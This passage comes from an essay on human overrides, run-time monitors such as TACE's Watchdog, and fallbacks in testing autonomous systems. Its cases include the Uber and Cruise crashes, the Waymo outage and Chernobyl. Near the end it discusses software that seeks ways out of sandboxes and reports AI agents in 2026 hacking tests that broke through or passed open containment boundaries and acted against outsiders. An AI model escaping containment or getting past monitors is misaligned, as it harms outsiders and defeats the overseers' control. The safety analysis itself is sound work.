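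A manual override can make a test more dangerous if it becomes a reason to accept weaker protection elsewhere. Uber had technical reasons for switching off the Volvo system, but its emergency plan also depended on the operator. That dependence made it easier to run a car whose automatic braking was in some respects worse than the factory version.

Uber's accident record had given little warning. In 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car. Waymo's record of actual collisions was similar. In one of Uber's other four cases, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency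 braking on.

### Drivers who look and don't react

Better supervision might have stopped the Tempe operator from watching television, but experiments at Volvo Cars suggest that it wouldn't always be enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, and explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent this.

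The researchers call this an expectation mismatch. The drivers had seen the object but didn't understand that they needed to act. A camera that checks where an operator is looking, like the one Uber installed, would not have detected this problem.

The finding matters more than the exact percentage, because with 76 drivers, random variation alone would allow a true figure of anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Some drivers may also have been willing to hit a garbage bag, and a test track may feel safer than a road. Professional test operators know that the machine is unfinished, so they may expect it to fail more often than the drivers in the study did. Still, if operators did no better than these drivers, c would be at most 0.72 for this kind of conflict.

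A driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar delay between seeing and acting. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. With Level 2 on, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later than in manual driving and came closer in time to a collision. Most manual drivers responded before a hazard had fully developed. Automation also seemed to affect when drivers first looked at one pedestrian, but the researchers suspected this isolated result was due to chance.

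Psychologists use the term automation complacency for inadequate monitoring of a machine that usually works. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* illustrates the bias with drivers who followed their GPS into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. It also describes "cognitive surrender", a newer idea from two academics at the Wharton business school, in which people adopt an AI's judgement as their own.

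Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving the AI may reduce c as well as λ. Suppose engineers reduce the number of harmful events an AI would cause from 10 per million miles to 1. If its operators relax and the share of events they prevent falls from 90% to 50%, the rate in the test only halves, from 1 per million miles to 0.5 (ignoring any events the operators cause).

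People who supervise office software from a screen face a similar problem, because AI agents can produce work faster than people can review it. A Straits Times column cites an eight-month study at a US technology company in which higher productivity came with fatigue and weaker decisions. The column suggests borrowing from aviation, where pilots learn how each automated mode can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. Such training helps people understand a failure and act on it, but it is less likely to help someone who has watched a screen for hours without seeing one.

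### The argument from speed

The US Army has heard the opposite complaint, that people intervene too much. The Army and the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran simulations called System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), which put soldiers in charge of a simulated unit of 200 to 300 troops with large numbers of autonomous drones and ground robots. In 2020 Breaking Defense quoted an unnamed expert on the programme as saying that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". He warned that an AI slowed to human speed would lose.

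His argument was partly about reaction time. If a robot has to send a picture to a soldier and wait for permission to fire, a robot that doesn't wait will shoot first. The request also needs a radio link with enough capacity for pictures or video. Other speakers added that an AI can find tactics no person would have thought of, and that a supervisor who rejects whatever looks strange will reject the good ones too. But most of the strange tactics fail, and the AI finds the good ones only by trying many in simulation. In a real battle, a supervisor who rejected an unfamiliar plan would often be right.

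This is much weaker evidence than the Tempe investigation or the Volvo experiments. The expert gave no figures for how often soldiers intervened or how long this delayed their units. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* stated that the delays made units lose to others with less human involvement, but the Breaking Defense account it draws on contains only the expert's prediction, not a result.

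The simulation may also have favoured the machines. Breaking Defense called its world "radically simplified" and noted that AI could not yet do the same job in the real world. An interruption takes time in any simulation, but it can prevent mistakes only if the simulation includes the kind that people catch, such as mistaking a civilian for a soldier.

The expert was also describing two different arrangements. Requiring permission slows down every shot, while a manual override adds a delay only when someone uses it, so his point about permission is a poor argument against having an override. Soldiers who use one constantly, though, might slow the unit just as much. The soldiers' behaviour may be compatible with the Volvo result, because they were commanding unfamiliar machines in a fight, whereas the drivers had just spent half an hour in a car that worked.

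Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who opposes autonomous weapons, drew a different lesson, telling New Scientist, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that partial human oversight "will evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". If he is right, soldiers may later use a weapon without the override it had in testing, and the test will then have measured a safer arrangement than the one in use.

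### The X-62A's safety pilots

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt for flight research. AI programs have flown it since late 2022, and in 2023 it took part in the first dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and one flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024) writes for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that machine learning had historically been prohibited because of high risk and a lack of independent control. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI independently, but they did not need to do so during the dogfights.

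The safety pilots were probably part of the reason the Air Force allowed machine learning in flight, though Kohler doesn't say so outright. One objection had been the lack of independent control, which the pilots supplied. This is a strong argument for keeping an override. Without safety pilots, the Air Force might not have allowed these flights, and so might have learned nothing from them.

The pilots were one of several precautions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added such rules before the live flights, which started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks later. These steps mattered because a pilot's reactions could not protect against everything. In the head-on passes,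 Kohler writes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, a pilot who saw the AI turn the wrong way at the closest point would have had about 1.1 seconds to react.

The tests have continued with pilots aboard. The Aviationist (2026) reports that an AI from Lockheed Martin practised evading missiles at more than 100 test points, with test pilots ready to disengage it if necessary. In April 2026 another AI used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) describes a parallel programme that tested rules that stop an AI from exceeding limits set by its users. Neither account of the April flights mentions whether a pilot had to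 intervene.

The AI might soon have needed the switch, even though pilots didn't use it in the dogfights or, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, in the 21 flights before them. (The Air Force gives 21 as the total for the whole campaign.) If the AI needed rescuing on one flight in ten, the chance of completing 21 flights without a rescue would be 0.9²¹, or about 11%. The switch would also stay unused if a pilot failed to notice a dangerous situation that happened to end well.

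The record also doesn't show that the switch would have worked in an emergency. Pilots presumably disengaged the AI routinely at the end of an exercise, which would show that the mechanism functions, but they knew in advance that they would do so. They might not notice or understand a failure they weren't told to expect. Engineers could measure how reliably pilots do both by having the AI make a harmless mistake without telling them, as the Volvo researchers did with a garbage bag. Without such a trial, the flights give no value for c, because no event occurred that the pilots could have prevented.

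### Remote Agent and the value of time

In May 1999, NASA gave an AI program called Remote Agent control of parts of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft with an ion engine. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. Remote Agent received general goals, worked out a plan and issued the commands itself. It also diagnosed faults, including some that the team had simulated. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the engine, the camera, navigation and attitude control among the systems it controlled.

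The experiment began on a Monday morning and went well for almost a day, until Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine when it should have. According to a statement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Space Daily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), parts of the program were still running but the part that issued commands had stopped. The team noticed the problem and the run was interrupted, but testing continued until that Friday. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge "a couple of bugs" but report that the experiment met all its objectives.

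The people on the ground were better placed to deal with a failure than the operator in Tempe, even though they were much further from the machine. An ion engine has very low thrust, so a late shutdown changes a spacecraft's course slowly. The spacecraft could also wait for a new plan in an idle safe state. T in the takeover formula was therefore long, and a team of engineers who knew what the program was supposed to do next could examine the data together.

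Operators could also bypass the faulty program by sending commands from the ground directly to the flight software. One of the experiment's objectives was to show that operators could give Remote Agent anything from general goals to a traditional list of commands. So NASA tested some of the means of human control along with the AI, whereas the X-62A's emergency switch was not tested during the dogfights.

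The engineers would have learned little more without this control. They saw the AI fail before they dealt with it, whereas a safety driver usually has to act before the failure is complete. Remote Agent also shows that an override can help engineers learn more from a test. If the team had been unable to recover the spacecraft after the first bug, the experiment might have ended on Tuesday with some of its objectives unmet.

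### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks it can happen without designers intending it, as a result of the system's structure and of news coverage that focuses on whoever was nearest.

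Early headlines blamed human error for the accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission also found that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", but it criticised the plant's management and the wider system too. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had given them misleading information, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the pipes that failed first.

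Elish opens her paper with the Tempe crash, after which the operator faced possible criminal charges. The case fits her idea only in part. The operator would have had time to prevent the collision if she had been watching the road, and her employer, Uber, had forbidden her to use a phone. The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to guard against complacency. The operator was responsible for her inattention, but Uber had good reason to expect it from someone in her job and did little to prevent it.

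The drivers in Volvo's experiments come closer to what Elish means. They had their hands on the wheel and were looking at the object when they hit it. If one of them had been a test operator on a public road, most people watching the video would probably have called it negligence. A company should therefore find out how often people succeed at the task before it appoints a supervisor, or it may be appointing someone to take the blame. Removing the supervisor would make it harder to blame the nearest person, but in Tempe it would also have removed the only safeguard that could still have stopped the car.

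## What can stand in for a human override

When nobody can take over in time, a mechanism has to replace the human override. Designers can limit the AI's authority in advance, add a run-time monitor with a simpler backup controller, make the machine move to a safe state by itself, or fit a separate device that ends the operation. Many machines combine several of these.

| Mechanism | What it senses | What triggers it | What it does | How it fails |
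|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on authority | Often nothing except the command | A command outside the limit | Refuses the command, or leaves the equipment disconnected | The AI does harm within the limit |
| Run-time monitor and simpler controller | Position, speed, nearby hazards | A breach of a safety rule, or an approaching one | Transfers control from the AI to the simpler controller | It acts too late, uses wrong data or has no rule for the hazard |
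| Automatic move to a safe state | Faults, collisions, surroundings | A fault, a collision or a situation the AI can't resolve | Stops, pulls over or returns to a set point | The "safe" state is dangerous in the circumstances |
| Independent termination | Position or a radio signal | Departure from the permitted area, or a command | Cuts the power or destroys the vehicle | It acts needlessly, or the wreckage hurts someone |

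### Limits, safe states and termination

The U-2's breaker box limited authority by disconnecting equipment. A limit can also be a number, such as the highest speed or steepest bank angle that the control software accepts. Engineers can verify such a limit fairly easily because it works the same way whatever the AI commands. Like the breaker box, it can't prevent a bad decision that stays within the limit, so a car limited to 25 mph can still hit someone. A limit can also rule out the action that an emergency requires, as Uber's limit on automatic braking did in Tempe.

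Moving to a safe state takes more judgement, because the machine has to assess its own condition. A filing by Cruise (2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for paid robotaxi rides, describes how the company's cars sorted faults into five levels. The worst faults left a car the fewest options for where to stop. At level 1, a car finished its shift. At level 2, it returned to the depot under stricter driving limits, and at level 3 it pulled over at the roadside. At level 4, a backup system slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as intersections. At level 5, the main driving system had failed completely, so the car stopped quickly in its lane.

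The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce crash risk, and that the remaining risk may be far from minimal.

Independent termination is the most drastic of the four. Test ranges use it on rockets, missiles and some aircraft with nobody aboard. The device has its own power supply and its own receiver or position sensor, so it can work when everything else on the vehicle has failed. It protects people on the ground by sacrificing the vehicle, so it is unsuitable for vehicles that carry passengers or are above a crowded area. Because a false alarm would mean losing the vehicle needlessly, operators have good reason to try something milder first.

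### How early a monitor has to act

A run-time monitor needs another controller to switch to. In the simplex architecture, engineers pair a complex controller, such as an AI they can't fully verify, with a much simpler one that they can. The AI stays in control while the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety from its current state. The monitor keeps checking this condition and switches controllers before it stops being true. Engineers have to show that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work, but they don't have to prove anything about the AI for the hazards those three parts cover.

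Suppose the simple controller in a car does nothing except brake. The distance the car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking begins and a is the deceleration. At 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with braking at 6 m/s², the results for two delays are:

- 0.5 seconds: 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres
- 1.5 seconds: 22.5 + 18.75 = 41.25 metres

If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the first car stops 3.75 metres short of it, while the second hits it at about 11.6 m/s. The longer delay is realistic for an alert person. Most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead, according to Exponent, the engineering consultancy whose crash analysis is part of the Cruise filing.

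A monitor with a half-second delay has to act while the obstacle is still at least 26.25 metres away. If it waits until 20 metres to confirm the danger, the car will hit the obstacle even if the brakes work perfectly. The monitor must also allow for what the AI may do during the delay. If the AI is accelerating at 3 m/s², the car needs 30.6 metres. If a wet road halves the braking deceleration, the car needs 45 metres even without accelerating, so a proof that assumes dry roads doesn't hold in the rain.

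Designers can't solve this by making the monitor more cautious alone, because it would then keep interrupting an AI that was about to brake anyway. The US Air Force had a similar problem with a system that automatically pulls F-16s up when they are about to hit the ground. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* describes how some pilots, annoyed by "nuisance pull-ups" away from obstacles that weren't there, switched the system off and lost its protection. Pilots accepted it after it had improved and they knew it better.

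### TACE, a monitor for test flights

The Air Force also tests autonomous aircraft with a run-time monitor called Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE), which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed. TACE sits between the AI's computer and the aircraft's autopilot, where it monitors the AI's commands and sends the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the AI (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*).

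*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes a system whose main component, the Watchdog, checks data from the aircraft in flight against safety rules. The test director chooses the rules and the response to each breach before the flight. In tests for Edwards Air Force Base, the rules covered loss of the radio link, flight limits such as maximum bank angle, airspace boundaries and distance from other aircraft. When an aircraft broke a rule, the Watchdog took over from the AI and sent its own commands to the autopilot, for example to circle at a chosen point. The test director could then resume, change or end the test.

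TACE can also alter what the AI perceives. In one Edwards scenario, two small real aircraft searched for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and told the other, which flew over and came closer than the distance rule allowed, so the Watchdog sent them to separate holding points. Lutz and colleagues also planned to simulate GPS jamming and lost communications. Engineers can then see how an AI responds to a danger without creating it, although the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

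In July 2023, engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida gave a small aircraft a route that crossed its permitted boundary. Each time it approached the boundary, the Watchdog, a component separate from the AI, disengaged the AI and sent the aircraft back to a set point. The AI was following the forbidden route until the Watchdog stopped it, although Sandboxx credits the AI with making "the right decision". A boundary is one of the easiest rules to enforce, since the monitor needs only the aircraft's position. The five flights totalled 2.7 hours, which is too little to establish how often the Watchdog would fail.

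The engineers at Edwards ran the AI and the Watchdog on separate processors so that a malfunction in one wouldn't disable the other. But the Watchdog still relied on the aircraft's own data, so a wrong position could mislead both. Faster aircraft also need wider margins. In *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, Casem describes a later test with a 12-foot jet capable of about 250 knots. At that speed, it would cover 64 metres in half a second.

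When TACE intervenes, it hides what the AI would have done next, just as a test operator's intervention does. But the Watchdog follows rules that engineers wrote beforehand, so they know why it intervened, and it doesn't become complacent on a long flight. The laboratory presents TACE as an addition to human control, and Lutz and colleagues list a direct remote-control link as a required option. Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* describes TACE's use in another Air Force programme for evaluating new autonomy software. These tests therefore can't show whether a monitor is enough without a person as backup.

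### The Cruise crash

Robotaxis are a harder test because they use engineered fallbacks on public roads with nobody at the wheel. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to an empty Cruise robotaxi. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

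This second movement was the fallback. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response according to what the car had hit and where. A frontal collision with a person should have triggered an emergency stop, while after a side collision the car pulled over in the outermost lane. The software located the impact from tracking data recorded just before contact, when the laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. It therefore recorded a side impact.

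A second error made matters worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software treated the car as still needing to find a place to stop.

No part of the system recognised that a person was under the car. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Koopman points out that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The fallback worked as designed, but it was responding to a collision that hadn't happened.

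Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them and that a supervisor on board could have prevented the dragging. He is probably right about the supervisor, because the second movement lasted about seven seconds. Even Exponent, which produced its analysis for the company, concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

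It is less clear whether a supervisor could have prevented the first impact. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman, citing a calculation from the same analysis, writes that the car could have avoided the woman by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. At 18.4 mph, the stopping formula with 6 m/s² of braking allows a delay of only about a tenth of a second. A computer that braked harder might have stopped in time, but a person would have had to slow down earlier, on seeing her stuck in traffic. The robotaxi had instead accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time.

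Cruise responded with another engineered fallback. It recalled 950 vehicles for what NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, described as a defect in how they behaved after a collision, and it wrote an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. This makes the crash stronger evidence against Cruise's design than against engineered fallbacks in general. But Cruise corrected the rule only after the crash exposed the flaw, and a different kind of unusual collision may expose another.

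### What Cruise told the regulators

Because nobody was in the car, officials depended heavily on Cruise's recordings to find out what had happened. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. When staff briefed NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the mayor's office that day, they planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Internet trouble probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The video played properly at a meeting with the city's transport, police and fire departments, and those officials asked about the dragging.

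Journalists saw a version of the video that ended around the moment the robotaxi hit the woman. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out that the car had dragged her. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Eleven employees connected with the briefings left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. The Public Utilities Commission later fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

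The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and its owner General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It found no proof that employees had intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), commenting on the report, pointed out who the firm's clients were and how little it wrote about General Motors' role.

Cruise later made an admission that is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced that the company would pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, on a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The charge concerned a written record, whereas Quinn Emanuel had looked mainly at the briefings, but Cruise's acceptance of responsibility carries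 more weight than its own lawyers' more charitable reading.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut also disabled cellular networks and that Waymo, which had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, suspended its service that evening.

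Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage. But it said a surge of requests delayed the replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

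This can happen quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 10, because cars need help at different times. If a power cut makes many cars need help at once and requests rise to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the last in the queue will wait another five minutes, even though the staff are working as fast as before.

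Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That distinction helps to decide who should have reacted sooner, but the software created the demand that overwhelmed the staff. Waymo's remedy included a software update to help the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggested that staff might have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

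The power cut exposed a weakness in the design, which had an engineered fallback for stopping a car but sometimes relied on a person to get it moving again. Most of the reported trouble was congestion, which was much less harmful than the Cruise crash but affected many cars at once.

### Why two layers can fail together

A second layer of protection is valuable only if it works when the first has failed. The probability that both fail is

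P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(fallback fails given that the AI failed)

Suppose an AI fails on one trip in 10,000 and its fallback, tested separately, fails one time in 1,000. If the two are independent, both fail on one trip in 10 million. Now suppose 5% of the AI's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The chance that the fallback fails when the AI does rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%, so both fail on roughly one trip in 200,000, about 50 times as often.

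With the same numbers, engineers would reduce the combined risk more by removing shared causes than by improving the fallback itself. Making the fallback ten times more reliable would lower the risk by less than 2%, while removing half of the shared causes would lower it by almost half.

In the Cruise crash, the shared cause was faulty tracking. The software had lost proper track of the woman before the impact, and the collision system used the same tracking to choose its response. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pedestrian-dragging crash of this kind to show how an early error can spread to the stages that depend on it. The layer that finally stopped the car had no information about the woman, but it relied on the rotation of the car's wheels, so the tracking error couldn't affect it.

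In San Francisco, the power cut caused both failures. It darkened the traffic lights, which prompted the cars to request help, and it disrupted the cellular networks that can carry such requests. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog of requests, so it is uncertain how much the lost signal contributed. The surge in requests was enough on its own to connect the two failures, because so many cars needed help at once that staff had little time for each.

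People can also introduce a shared cause of failure. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". If the designers of both layers dismiss the same situation, separate processors and sensors won't help. Ordinary driving won't reveal the problem, because it tests the fallback mostly when the AI is working well. To estimate the second probability in the formula, engineers have to test the fallback in the situations where the AI has already failed, and with the sensor, power and communication faults that could disable both layers.

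### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft can safely circle at a set point only as long as its fuel or battery lasts. The danger of stopping a car depends on where it stops. A car that stops on a railway crossing or just after a bend on a fast road may be in more danger than one that continues slowly. After an earthquake, as Axios pointed out, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block the emergency services.

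Cruise had this problem before the 2023 crash, when its cars blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. If so, an attempt to keep stopped cars from blocking the road helped create the danger of a car moving when it should stay stopped.

The two companies also chose opposite remedies. Cruise's update would keep a car still after a collision like the one in 2023, while Waymo's was meant to keep cars moving at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Each is sensible in its setting. After a car has hit someone, waiting a few minutes may cause a traffic jam, but moving may kill the person underneath. When the lights are out and the path is clear, waiting for confirmation does little good and can block the street.

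Koopman's advice that a car should wait for remote staff after a collision is sound in the first case, even though relying on remote staff in general caused trouble in the second. The software must identify which case it is in to apply the right rule, and Cruise's software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side one. A rule that keeps a car still after any collision until a person has checked would depend much less on the software getting this right, but it would leave more cars blocking the road after minor bumps.

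## How far a test setting contains the consequences

Developers often accept a weaker fallback in a test than they would in service, or give people no override at all, because it is only a test. Whether that is a good reason depends on who and what the test setting protects if the system fails. The U-2 flight had no override for the radar and put almost nobody at risk. During Uber's test drive in Tempe, the car killed a woman who was not involved in the test, even though an operator was at the wheel.

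### Four kinds of protection

A test boundary can protect people in four ways. The consequences of a failure may be simulated, like the missile launchers that ARTUµ was searching for. Exposure may be limited, so that a failure can reach only a few people or machines, or can happen only during a short period. The effects may be reversible, as when engineers restore a wiped computer from a copy. Finally, testers may exclude outsiders, so that only people who are taking part can get hurt. (If they can't, they also face the question of whether those outsiders have agreed to the risk.)

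| Setting | Simulated consequences | Limited exposure | Reversible effects | Outsiders excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mission | Only for the simulated parts | Usually | Yes for a lost exercise, no for a lost aircraft | Mostly |
| Closed range | No, though dummies can replace people | Yes | Damage to equipment, but not injuries | Yes, while the machine stays inside |
| Public road | No | Only by limiting speed, distance or hours | Minor damage, but not injuries | No |
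| Software sandbox | Yes, if the targets are fake | Yes, while it is sealed | Yes inside it, often not outside | Yes, while it is sealed |

A simulated mission protects people only from the parts that are simulated. The U-2 was a real aircraft with a pilot aboard, so simulating the missiles would not have made the flight any safer if ARTUµ had been flying it. On a closed range the physical forces are real, and everyone outside depends on the machine staying inside the fence, so ranges add monitors and termination devices. A public road offers the least protection. Waymo limited its exposure by driving only 65,000 miles without operators in its first period of driverless testing, but it couldn't keep other people off the streets.

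A software sandbox is a computing environment that engineers isolate from other systems, and all four of its protections depend on that isolation. It seems to be the safest of these settings, since the targets can be fake and engineers can delete everything afterwards. But if a program escapes, the consequences are real, the program may reach any computer on the internet, the owners of those computers are outsiders, and nobody can recall data that it has copied. By contrast, a drone that leaves a test range usually gets only as far as its fuel allows.

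### The expected-harm calculation

A simple formula explains when it is reasonable to test a machine that nobody understands well:

expected harm = probability of failure × severity × exposure

Suppose an experimental program fails destructively in one run out of five. A failure can reach only one computer, which would take 10 hours to repair, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2 hours of repair per run. A mature program fails once in 10,000 runs, but a failure can reach 1,000 computers that would each take 10 hours to repair. Its expected harm is 0.0001 × 10 × 1,000 = 1 hour per run. The experimental program is 2,000 times more likely to fail, but its expected harm is only twice as large because a failure can reach only one computer.

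The tight limits also make it less important to estimate the probability of failure accurately. Even if the experimental program failed every time, the harm would be 10 hours per run. This is the best argument for testing without an override, because the probability of failure is often what the test is meant to measure. Engineers can run the test without knowing it if they know the severity and the exposure.

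The argument collapses if the boundary leaks. Suppose that one failure in a hundred gets out and reaches 1,000 computers, where the damage costs 100 hours each. The expected harm per run is now

0.2 × (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100,000) ≈ 202 hours

If a boundary failure would raise the worst case from 10 hours of harm to 100,000, even a 1% chance of failure raises the expected harm about a hundredfold, to roughly 1,000 hours. It is therefore unsafe to run the test without knowing how likely the boundary is to fail.

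Repeating a test raises the chance of a leak. In the example, the chance is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%, per run. Over 122 runs, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998¹²², or about 22%. Over 1,000 runs, it is about 86%.

Some software can look for ways out of its test environment, which a test car doesn't do. The chance of a leak therefore also depends on how capable the software is. A sandbox that contained an earlier AI model may not contain a more capable one, even if nobody has changed the sandbox.

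### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. The accident is a useful precedent, although no AI was involved. Engineers were testing whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power the reactor's cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised its explanation of the accident in *The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1* (1992), usually called INSAG-7.

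The staff had disabled several automatic protections, and the Soviet account of 1986 gave a reason for each:

- They isolated the emergency core cooling system so that it wouldn't start needlessly during the test. The test programme called for this.
- They blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test if it failed.
- They changed or blocked shutdown signals based on the water level and steam pressure, in order to keep an unstable reactor running.

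The first two served the test, at least in part. But the grid controller in Kiev had asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test, and the cooling system stayed isolated for about eleven hours with no benefit to the experiment.

INSAG-7 concluded that neither the isolated cooling system nor the altered water and steam signals had contributed to the accident's start or scale. It also corrected the earlier claim that blocking the turbine signal had broken the rules. It is uncertain whether that signal would have saved the reactor, because it would have inserted the same control rods that the operators inserted by hand half a minute later.

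The worst problem at Chernobyl was the control rods. They had graphite sections that displaced water as they entered the core, which at first could increase the power in the lower part instead of reducing it. Engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had told the operators at Chernobyl. The operators were also running the reactor at about 200 megawatts of heat, although the test programme specified at least 700, and had withdrawn far more rods than the rules allowed. In this state, extra boiling in the core increased the power. INSAG-7 judged that pressing the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the rods, may have been the decisive factor in the final surge.

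The operators at Chernobyl had a manual shutdown, and using it probably made things worse. The plant had treated the experiment as a test of electrical equipment and had not properly reviewed how it would affect the reactor's safety. The staff were thinking about a turbine, but the severity and exposure in the formula were those of a reactor 3 kilometres from a town, and none of the four protections applied.

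Testers can be justified in disabling a protection, because some measurements require it. At Chernobyl, the disabled protections that look most reckless in hindsight contributed least to the accident. Running the reactor below the planned power and with fewer control rods inserted than required contributed much more, and the measurement needed neither.

### AI agents that reached the real world

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking ability. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by running commands on a computer over many steps. Agents at the American company OpenAI broke through the boundary meant to contain the test. At its rival Anthropic, the boundary had been left open by mistake, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately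 left part of its own boundary open.

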